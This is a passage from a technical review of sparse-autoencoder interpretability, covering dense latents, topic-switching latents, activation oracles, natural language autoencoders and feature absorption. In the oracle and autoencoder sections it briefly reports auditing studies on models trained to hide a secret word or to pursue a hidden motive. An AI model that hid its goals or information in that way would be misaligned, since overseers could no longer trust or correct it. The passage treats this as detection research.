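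To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final state by a matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The class linked to uncertainty involves directions in that state that have almost no influence on the scores, even though the state has large components along them. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least influence and calculated what share of each latent's encoder direction lies in the space they span. The share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of the last layer's latents. Three quarters of the remaining latents were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

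A direction with no direct influence on the model's prediction can still affect it indirectly. Before the multiplication, the model rescales its state to a standard size. A large value along such a direction makes the state longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else and the model's scores for different tokens move closer together. This makes the prediction less confident, which raises its entropy. One pair of opposite latents, 13748 and 14325, fits this account well. Their combined activation closely follows the entropy of the model's predictions. Deleting their direction lowered the entropy, and the effect was much smaller when the rescaling was held fixed.

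"How unsure the model is about the next token" describes that pair in one sentence. But other latents in the class had almost no effect on entropy, and what they do is unclear. The test for this class shows which direction a latent points in but doesn't explain what the latent does.

### Exact descriptions that the examples do not show

Some dense features are easy to label from examples. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million. One responds to commas and another to newlines. Commas are visible in the text, so an explainer given twenty highlighted commas will probably produce the right label, however common commas are. The dictionary came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces the outputs of a model's feed-forward networks. Its dense features aren't opposite pairs,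 so the geometry that Sun and colleagues found doesn't hold for every kind of dictionary.

The features for position, initial letters and uncertainty are different because they track something that isn't a property of the highlighted words. A feature for a letter can fire on tokens that don't begin with that letter, because it affects the next token. An excerpt from the middle of a document doesn't show how far into the document it is. An explainer that looks for a shared topic will find none or settle on an accidental one. Sun and colleagues found the right descriptions by measuring quantities such as distance and entropy across thousands of tokens and comparing them with the features. The difficulty was in finding the description, so a longer label based on the same excerpts would not have helped.

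The usual tests would also underrate these descriptions. A scorer that receives 32 tokens from an unknown place in a document can't tell whether they are near the beginning, so even a perfect label for a latent that tracks position in the whole text would score close to chance. A fair test would have to give the scorer the position of each excerpt. Latents that track uncertainty are an intermediate case, because a reader can guess that most models will be confident about the word after "the United States of", but can't know the entropy of a particular model's prediction without running it.

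Most dense latents have no known description. Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of them, even though the classes for letters and uncertainty together could cover up to 60% of those in the last layer. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may be simple to describe in terms of a quantity nobody has measured yet. Failing to label a latent from examples doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

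### The principal component

The remaining class concerns the first principal component, the direction along which the model's states vary most. In Gemma 2 2B, one pair of opposite latents consistently reconstructs most of this direction. Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret these latents, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove them.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trace this direction to massive activations, extremely large values in a few places in the state and on a few tokens. Models use them to create attention sinks, tokens that draw attention from the rest of the text largely regardless of their content. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, this direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance of the states. "The signal behind attention sinks" is a reasonable short description of the direction,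 although it would mean little to a reader who hadn't heard of attention sinks.

The individual latents are another matter. Let $v$ be the direction and $a$ the state's value along it. A single latent that points along $v$ can reconstruct this part of the state, but so can two latents with the directions

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u \qquad\qquad d_- = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$, and $\theta$ is any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. If both latents have the activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v$. An SAE that limits only the number of active latents has little reason to prefer one solution to another, so each training run can settle on a different one.

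Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how much the model's predictions worsened when they deleted each one, and checked whether a similar latent existed in an SAE from another run. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the 50 most important latents had a match, compared with 46.6% of all latents in the dictionary. Most of the top 50 were fragments of the principal component.

The pair solution has a total activation of $a/\cos\theta$, compared with $a$ for the single latent. When Delisle and Tan penalized total activation, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The penalty made the solution more repeatable but did not reduce it to a single latent, since most of the top latents were still only partly aligned with $v$.

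These findings qualify the claim that dense latents are "features, not bugs". The direction is real and the model relies on it, but a fragment of it means little alone. The fragment is therefore a badly chosen unit, and a label for it would describe something that arose by chance in one training run. Gemma 2 2B seems to be a fortunate case, because Delisle and Tan found two latents there that align closely with the component and recur in every run. The fragments are not always dense, since in Llama 3.1 8B they fire almost only on the token that marks the beginning of a text.

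Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the principal component before training the SAE and add it back to the output. They had one language model label the 100 most important latents and another score the labels against random text. In Pythia-1.4B, the average AUC rose from 0.55, which is close to guessing, to 0.73. It also rose in GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The top 100 contains different latents after the change, so the gain comes largely from replacing latents that were hard to label.

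### Dictionaries without dense latents

Another approach is to train SAEs that have no dense latents. The standard penalty on activity depends only on the average number of active latents, so one latent that fires on 40% of tokens costs as much as eight that fire on 5% each. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the firing rate. With $p_i$ for the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, the penalty is proportional to

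$$\sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the rate at which the extra term starts to dominate. If $p_0$ is 10%, the single dense latent costs 2.0 and the eight sparser ones cost 0.6 in total.

The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Label scores weighted by frequency stayed the same or improved. McDougall and colleagues later used a similar penalty for Gemma Scope 2 and found that a strong version removes every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists this among the characteristics of the release.

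The arithmetic above shows why better scores might be misleading. An SAE can lower its penalty by splitting a dense latent into pieces, whether or not the pieces mean anything. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may only hide the problem by turning one uninterpretable latent into several. In the discussion of the part of their post that introduces the method, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objects that dense latents may be the natural directions of a subspace the model uses, and that splitting them could move the dictionary further from the model while raising its label scores. One of the researchers replies that something like this is quite plausible.

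The ablation experiment strengthens the objection. If the states contain a signal that is nearly always present, a dictionary without dense latents must either divide the signal among many latents or fail to reconstruct it. Dividing it could sometimes make labelling easier. A latent that tracks position in the sentence might split into one for the first three words and others for later stretches, each with an obvious label. But dividing the signal could equally produce latents that fire on an arbitrary part of the original range in an arbitrary set of texts. Comparing average scores can't show which of these happens. A more direct test would be to take a known dense signal, such as position, and check how many latents in the new dictionary carry it and whether their labels mention it.

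## Features whose meaning depends on the surrounding text

Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied seem to represent different topics in different texts. Many ordinary features also depend on context, but their labels can include that context. It may not be possible to write a label for a feature that has no fixed meaning.

### When a label can include the context

A feature that fires only on "the" in mathematical prose depends on context, since it stays at zero on the same word in a novel, but its condition for firing never changes. The description "the word 'the' in mathematical prose" states that condition in full. The condition for the "stop" feature from the first section is similar, as are those that semantic regexes, a formal notation for descriptions, can express.

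An explainer may still leave out half of such a condition, and a detection test may not reveal the omission. Consider a feature that fires on "the" only in mathematical text. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of tokens, independently at each position, and 2% of all text is mathematical. About 81% of 32-token excerpts then contain "the", so the label "the word 'the'" would get an AUC of only 0.60 against random text. The label "mathematical prose" would get 0.998, even though it omits the word.

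The word "here" depends on context in a different way. It means Paris in a letter from Paris and Oslo in a letter from Oslo. A dictionary can give the rule, "the place where the speaker is", but it can't list the places. A feature that works like this fires according to

$$f(x,t) > 0 \iff \text{token } t \text{ concerns } c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is whatever the feature stands for in text $x$. A fixed label can at most give the rule that determines $c(x)$, and never its current value.

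How much this matters depends on whether a reader can apply the rule. Anyone who knows where a letter comes from can work out what "here" means in it. But two opposite latents might divide a text's two main topics between them, with nothing in the text to settle which latent gets which topic. A reader with the label "one of the text's two main topics" could separate the topics but would have to guess the assignment, and would guess correctly for about half the texts. No fixed label can supply the one missing bit for each text, but a single example from the text would.

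### Latents that switch with the topic

Sun and colleagues noticed that some dense latents fire on long unbroken stretches of text, and that position in the text doesn't explain this. Like most dense latents, they come in opposite pairs, and activity often switches from one latent in a pair to the other when the text moves to a new topic or entity. The table shows what three pairs seemed to track in two texts each.

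| Pair | Text | One latent fires on | The opposite latent fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7541 and 2009, layer 12 | A | facts about a casino | the search for a buyer |
| | B | healthcare | a press conference |
| 15275 and 11449, layer 13 | C | children's mental health | mentions of a podcast |
| | D | promotions at the Dave & Buster's chain | financial measures |
| 14906 and 14599, layer 12 | E | descriptions of a game | the teams, winning and losing |
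| | F | words and numbers about sunrise | years or locations |

To test whether the latents influence what the model writes, the team gave Gemma 2 2B texts of at least 400 tokens. For each latent in a pair, they collected the passages of at least five tokens on which it had fired. The model then continued each text three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent. For steering, the team removed the part of the model's state that lay along the pair's directions, then added the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had shown earlier in that text. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each continuation was closer to one latent's passages or the other's, or whether this was unclear.

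The normal continuation may already favour one of the latents, so the team looked only at cases where steering changed the verdict. If steering only added noise, about half of these changes would go in the intended direction. The actual share was 81.5% for the pair 15275 and 11449, and 76.5% for 14906 and 14599. In the casino article, steering towards one latent produced more about the casino, and steering towards the other produced more about the sale.

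The team then repeated the judging with passages from other texts on which the same latents had fired. For the 11 pairs with the best flip rates, the judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

Part of this gap comes from the set-up, because the continuation of an article about a casino will resemble other parts of that article. But if these latents had stable, concrete meanings, a judge should have been able to match the results more often. For example, if steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge latent makes a model write about the bridge, a judge can match the output to passages about the bridge from any text. The high rate of unclear verdicts is therefore good evidence that these latents don't each stand for one concrete topic.

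This is weaker evidence that the latents have no general meaning. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might represent an abstract property that is hard to interpret. In both example texts, for instance, latent 2009 fires on something that is happening (a search for a buyer, a press conference), while latent 7541 fires on the subject matter. A distinction between current events and background would fit both texts, and steering towards background would produce facts about casinos in one article and healthcare in the other. Two texts are far too few to establish such a label. A better test would ask people to use a proposed label to predict which latent will fire on which topic in a new text. If they did no better than chance whatever label they were given, the case for binding would be much stronger.

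The team also asked Gemini to explain latent 7541 from five examples at a time. When the examples came from one text, it wrote explanations like "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". When they came from different texts, it wrote explanations like "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Sun and colleagues note that some loss of detail is expected, since an explanation of any latent can overfit when all the examples come from one text. A standard pipeline draws its examples from many texts, so it would give this latent a vague label.

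The 11 pairs account for only 22 of the catalogue's roughly 82,000 latents across five layers. But at least one latent in each pair fires on more than 20% of tokens, so a reader would see them often. The test covered only pairs like these, so it doesn't show whether rarer latents also bind to topics.

### An earlier case in BERT

Several years earlier, researchers had seen a feature appear to change its meaning between texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron, although it is an entry in the model's state, not an intermediate value in a feed-forward network. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that gave a neuron its highest values.

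Neuron 221 activated most strongly on questions about the meaning of songs in a dataset of Quora questions. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, it activated most strongly on events introduced by a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who had seen only one of these datasets could have confidently written a label that failed on the other two.

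Two people annotated each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random samples. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. However, randomly chosen directions had patterns in 82% of their sets, about the same as neurons, so a clear pattern in a direction's top examples doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

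Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's states. Each dataset occupies its own region, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a subject, but the subject differs from one region to the next. The annotators' readiness to see patterns also contributed.

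Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The team sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs in any one dataset, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

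The obvious remedy is to draw examples from a mixture of sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that its results may avoid the illusion because its examples come from The Pile, a corpus built from many smaller ones. It also studies neurons that promote a specific next token, which should behave more consistently. It notes, however, that the problem could return if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text.

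The BERT results suggest that this would happen often. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in one dataset with its ten highest in another, the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, all ten activations from one dataset were higher than all ten from the other, so the top ten of the combined data would all come from one dataset. An explainer would again see only one pattern, and mixing the datasets would have hidden the other. Sampling examples separately from each dataset would avoid this.

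BERT's neuron 221 is easier to describe than a context-binding latent. It always has the same value for the same sentence, so a list of sentence types could in principle describe it. No such list could be completed for a context-binding latent, because it takes on a new topic in each text.

### Steering effects that change with the prompt

A latent's decoder direction is the same in every text. If steering along it produces facts about casinos in one article and about healthcare in another, the difference must arise in later layers, which combine that direction with the rest of the model's state.

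*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports something similar for what it calls pointer-like features, which are involved in operations such as copying an item from the prompt. Their effects on the output are spread over many directions, as expected if their target changes with each prompt. The paper suggests that a fixed steering vector may not be enough to control copying or binding. Such a feature could still have a useful label, because readers can apply the rule "promotes the item to be copied" to a new prompt, much as they can with the rule for "here".

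*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tests features of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on the same six prompts. Three invite introspection, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and three ask for practical instructions, such as a recipe for tomato soup. The paper argues that a label based on top-activating examples can describe when a feature is active instead of what it causes.

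Steering strength complicates all these experiments. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), steering a latent labelled "references to the effects of coffee on health" worked well at a factor of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the model's output at 8. An effect may therefore seem to vary with context partly because the chosen strength suits one prompt better than another. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the strength separately for each text, but they used only one multiple of the latent's earlier activation.

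### Training a model to describe activations

If a latent has no fixed meaning, researchers can describe what it stands for each time it matters instead of giving it one label. The same-text explanations of latent 7541 were a simple version of this. A more ambitious method trains a language model to take internal states as input and describe them in words.

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about another model's states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it to a wider range of questions. Their oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers give it a prompt such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" with question marks as placeholders for the states. After an early layer, they add a state $v$ to the oracle's own state $h$ at a placeholder:

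$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of $v$ and multiplying by the length of $h$ keeps the two on the same scale. The oracle then trains on about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers questions about instructions that the examined model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose states it received.

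An oracle could succeed at many such tasks by recovering the original text from the states and answering from that, which would make it no more informative than the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested it on information that the text did not contain. In one test, they used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, the examined models had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle received states from a prompt that contained only a person's name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without the training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

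These results show that an oracle can do more than reread the prompt, but it is often wrong. It also tends to answer even when it has little evidence, because it isn't trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. When one oracle was asked why a model had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

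Natural language autoencoders, the method from the second section in which one model describes a state and another rebuilds it, need no questions or known answers. In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes ordinary texts. The describing model learns to produce each summary from the state at the end of the text, and the rebuilding model learns to produce that state from the summary. This stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the describing model writes several descriptions of each state and gets a higher reward for those that help the rebuilding model reconstruct the state more accurately. Early attempts without the first stage sometimes ended in garbled text, even as the reconstruction improved.

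In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. Researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and "habit" to "house" throughout the description, rebuilt a state from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's real state. When they added it at a suitable strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half of its completions used the new rhyme. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using in that text.

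The descriptions can also reveal concepts that a dictionary lacks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive behind a model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual habits but none for the motive that connected them.

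### False details in the descriptions

The main weakness of these descriptions is that they contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and that claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Nobody can check a claim about what the model is thinking by reading the original text, as they can with a claim about the text's contents.

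The effect of further training is disputed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in Claude models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the models' behaviour.

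Chen also points out that the training can give two descriptions the same reward even though they make different claims. The best reconstruction from a description is the average of all the states that fit it. Suppose each state is a single number. One description fits −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 half the time and −1.41 and 1.41 a quarter of the time each. Both average 0 and have a mean squared error of 1, so they earn the same reward. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for the whole distribution of states that fit it. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

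A description can also be accurate enough to rebuild a state without explaining what the model does with it, just as a name and address identify a person without explaining how that person behaves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises this objection in its title. A good reconstruction score alone doesn't answer the objection, but the rabbit experiment does for one state, because changing the description changed the rhyme.

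### Why a single latent is harder to describe this way

Oracles and natural language autoencoders usually describe a model's whole state. They can't show what a context-binding latent like 7541 means in a casino article if they receive only that latent's contribution. The contribution is the latent's activation multiplied by its decoder direction, so it points the same way in every text, and the formula above removes any difference in length. An oracle would therefore receive exactly the same input for a text about a casino and one about healthcare.

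*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses decoder directions alone to label latents. The method adds a latent's direction to the states of a Gemma 3 model and trains the later layers to write the latent's label. The training labels come from Neuronpedia and are first filtered for quality by a language model. The trained model then labels latents it has not seen, without text examples. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of the latents in three test sets. Without training, the same model's agreement was at most 2.5%.

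The method can combine meanings. When Meng and colleagues added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", the model generated "love of coffee". Its labels can also be more precise than the Neuronpedia labels they are supposed to match. For one latent whose top examples all peak on the word "forever", the model's label was "forever", while Neuronpedia's was "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Agreement with Neuronpedia therefore isn't the same as correctness, as the team acknowledges.

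SAEVerbalizer produces one description per latent, though, so it has the same limit as an ordinary label when a latent's meaning depends on context. Its scores are also little help in assessing context-binding latents, because the filter keeps only latents whose top examples share a coherent pattern and would probably reject most latents that mean something different in each text.

Information about what such a latent currently stands for must come from the rest of the state, states at other tokens, or the text itself. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the describing model read several layers and positions at once, which could help if an earlier token holds the information. Their extensions improved results on auditing tasks and reduced false claims, although long training worsened performance on some of them. Bazzani and Mossing were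 not trying to describe single latents.

### What is lost without a fixed label

With a catalogue of labels, a researcher can search for a concept, find the latents that represent it and monitor them in new texts. Descriptions of individual activations don't allow this, because each one exists only after someone has chosen a text and a token. Researchers can search the descriptions afterwards, but they can't use them to look up in advance which part of the model to watch. Karvonen and colleagues accept a similar loss in their own method, where an oracle's answers don't provide reusable parts from which researchers can build an account of how a model works.

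A fixed label is also easier to prove wrong, because it predicts when a latent will fire in texts that nobody has examined yet. Detection and simulation test those predictions. A description of one activation makes no prediction about other texts, so it could be wrong without any later observation contradicting it. Reconstruction can check such a description, but only as a whole. On average, deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

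Another obstacle is the amount of text a natural language autoencoder generates, about 500 tokens for each state it describes. At EleutherAI's figure of 30 tokens per label, labelling 1.5 million features takes about 45 million tokens of output. The autoencoder would generate as many to describe every token of one 90,000-token text, about the length of a short novel, and as many again for the next text of that length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

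Most latents don't need a new description for each text. "Arabic script" means the same thing in every document, and describing it anew each time would only add opportunities for error. For context-binding latents, it would take less work to keep a fixed label for the rule, such as "one of the text's main topics", and add a temporary label for the text at hand, such as "here, facts about the casino". An explainer could write the temporary label from a few passages in the first half of a text, and a scorer could test it on the second half. This test would also show whether the specific explanations of latent 7541 were accurate or had overfitted their five examples.

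## Features defined by combinations, exceptions and unrelated cases

A context-binding latent has no fixed condition that a label could describe. Many other features do have a fixed condition, but it combines several simpler ones. Some of these combinations are easy to describe in one sentence, while others barely fit.

### Five kinds of combination

| Kind | Rule | Real feature | A short description |
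|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | A and B together | A latent that combines "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" | "Einstein" |
| Sequence | A directly before B | Latent 7599, layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B | "the phrase 'working on'" |
| Exception | A but not B | Latent 6510, layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B | "words that start with S, except 'short' and some others" |
| Unrelated cases | A or B | Latent 1343 in an SAE for GPT-2 small | "time words and, weakly, 'Republican' and 'Democrat'" |
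| Grammatical relation | A is the subject or object of B | Latent 3663 in a one-layer model | "verbs with a body part as subject or object" |

The Einstein latent comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. The second SAE split the Einstein direction into the three parts in the table. Einstein's name is a better label than the list of parts, which would fit Max Planck equally well. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a different list, from an earlier version of the experiment: "German", "Physicist" and "starts with E".

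Unlike a conjunction, a sequence depends on word order. A feature for the phrase "working on" should stay at zero on "She is on leave but still working", which contains both words but not in that order. Other features are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that latent 1343 fires mainly on words such as "today" and "morning", and weakly on the names of American political parties. Methods that produce several descriptions per feature are meant for cases like this.

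The length of a description depends on how many terms the feature needs, since each extra term adds only a word or two. Suppose that each simple condition holds on 5% of tokens, independently of the others. Three conditions joined by "and" then hold on one token in 8,000, and four on one in 160,000. A feature that fires reasonably often therefore can't combine many independent conditions with "and". "Or" and "except" have no such limit, because a feature can fire on 50 unrelated things, or skip 50 words, and still fire often.

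The effect of omitting a term also depends on the type of rule. If a label gives only one of two such conditions joined by "and", its precision is 5%. If it omits one of five equally common cases joined by "or", its recall is 80%. But if a rule covers 500 equally common words, omitting one exception lowers precision by only about 0.2 percentage points, so exceptions are easy to overlook.

### Feature absorption

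Chanin and colleagues studied latents that seem to detect the first letter of a word. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. These probes are simple classifiers that take the model's state as input. Latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it stays at zero on some words that the probe classifies correctly, such as "short". A more specific latent, 1085, fires on "short" instead.

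Latent 1085 also supplies the "starts with S" information that latent 6510 would normally supply for the word "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's state. Deleting it affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than deleting any other latent. The effect disappeared when the team first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. Absorption therefore makes both latents' labels misleading. "Words that start with S" is too broad for latent 6510, and "the word 'short'" describes when latent 1085 fires but omits its effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

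An SAE can learn latents defined by combinations and exceptions because training pushes it to use few latents at a time. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, one latent came to fire on "feature 0 but not feature 1", and another latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. This solution reconstructs the data just as well with less total activation, which training penalizes. If the two features' directions are perpendicular and have length 1, separate latents need a total activation of 2 when both features are present, while one latent along their sum needs only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

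The true condition for latent 6510 is a rule with a list of exceptions. If the latent fired only on words that start with S, an F1 of 0.81 would mean that it missed 32% of them. In a vocabulary with 500 such words, that would be 160 exceptions, though some may have causes other than absorption. A 20-word label has room to list about 14. "Words that start with S, unless a more specific latent covers them" is short enough, but a reader would need the rest of the catalogue to apply it.

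These holes are words on which the latent doesn't fire, so top-activating examples can't reveal them. Close negatives could reveal the holes if they included many words that start with S.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. They measured it with

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words on which another latent has taken over}}{\text{words that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

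A word counts in the numerator only if all the main latents for the letter are at zero and a single other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. This probably makes the measure an underestimate. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the information about the letter to a different token.

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides a broad latent into narrower ones. For the letter L, one SAE has a latent for lowercase and another for uppercase, and each has a short, accurate label. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as

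$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \text{ for } j \neq l$$

where $\theta$ stands for the broad latent and $\theta_1$ to $\theta_r$ for the narrower ones. The pieces cover the original without overlapping. In absorption, by contrast, the broad latent remains but fails to fire on part of a narrower concept.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the opposite outcome, in which one latent for a family such as fruit replaces the latents for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose that $k$ members of the family are active together, that each adds its own detail of size $\alpha$, and that every active latent costs $\lambda$. Using only the family latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, while using the specific latents costs $k\lambda$. The family latent is cheaper when

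$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

This formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 of the team's artificial test cases. The family latent is easy to label as "fruit", but the dictionary no longer distinguishes apples from pears.

### Verbs and body parts

In the philosophy paper *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) examines latent 3663 from the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. It is one of four latents noticeably active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim". Its machine-written label mentions physical actions and states "involving force or effort". After looking at its top examples, which include "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", Grindrod suggests that the latent fires on verbs that take a body part as an argument,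 such as a subject or object.

If this is right, a grammatical relation is easy to describe in one sentence, because English already has words for grammar. But the evidence is weak, because in all three examples the body part comes just before the verb, so "a verb soon after a body part" fits them equally well. The *Moby-Dick* sentence doesn't help. The model processes text from left to right, so "mouth", which comes after "growing", can't have caused the activation, which was also only 8% of the latent's maximum. A sentence such as "After bandaging his knees, Tom telephoned" would distinguish between the two descriptions. If the latent fired on "telephoned", it would be responding to word order rather than grammar.

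The machine-written label for latent 3962, another of the four, lists first-person pronouns, actions and adverbs about the passage of time. This reads like a set of separate cases, but Grindrod reads it as a conjunction, verbs that concern the passage of time and apply to the first person. A human annotator wrote "Words predicting me/myself/I ?". If the annotator is right, inputs with little in common share one simple effect on the next word. An "and" in a label can mean that a feature needs all the conditions or that any one of them is enough, and the usual prompts don't require explainers to specify which.

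### Splitting labels into their parts

A forum post, *exploring decomposability of sae features*, tested whether latents respond to everything their labels imply. The author took random latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and had ChatGPT divide each one into five parts, as one might divide "Einstein" into "German", "physics", "relativity" and so on. ChatGPT then wrote three phrases for each part, and the author measured the latent's activation on all 15 phrases.

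About 35% of the latents responded to every part of what their labels covered. Others responded mainly to a narrower part. One latent, labelled "terms related to historical and political context in Denmark", fired mostly on phrases about war, especially the German occupation. About a third of the latents never fired. The author attributes much of this to phrases that described characters without containing them, such as a description of curly braces. This doesn't explain why a latent labelled as responding to statistical terms stayed at zero on regressions, correlations and p-values. Its top examples looked unrelated to the label.

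These percentages are weaker evidence about the labels than they seem, partly because the test treats the parts as alternatives. One of the post's sample phrases for the "physicist" part of Einstein describes laboratory experiments and doesn't mention him. A latent that requires all the parts at once should stay at zero on that phrase, so some of the latents that fail the test may be conjunctions with good labels.

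The test also can't show that a label is too narrow, because every phrase comes from the label. On Neuronpedia, newer explainers describe the Denmark latent as "Denmark, Danish places, or people", which is broader than the label the author tested. Phrases about Danish history and politics could not have revealed that breadth. (The post gives the latent's number as 6772, but Neuronpedia has the label under 6722.) The author also acknowledges that the test needs a larger sample.

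### Quantities spread over several features

Sometimes each label is accurate but the catalogue still omits what matters. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined what each group represents. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the group for days of the week arranges them in a circle in the right order, and so does the group for months. For day number $\alpha$, the position on an ideal circle would be

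$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

If a group of latents represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points in order around a circle, moving two days ahead is always a turn of about 103 degrees. The label "Monday" might fit one latent in the group and predict its activations perfectly. But a reader couldn't learn from a set of such labels that the model has the days in order, or that it uses the order.

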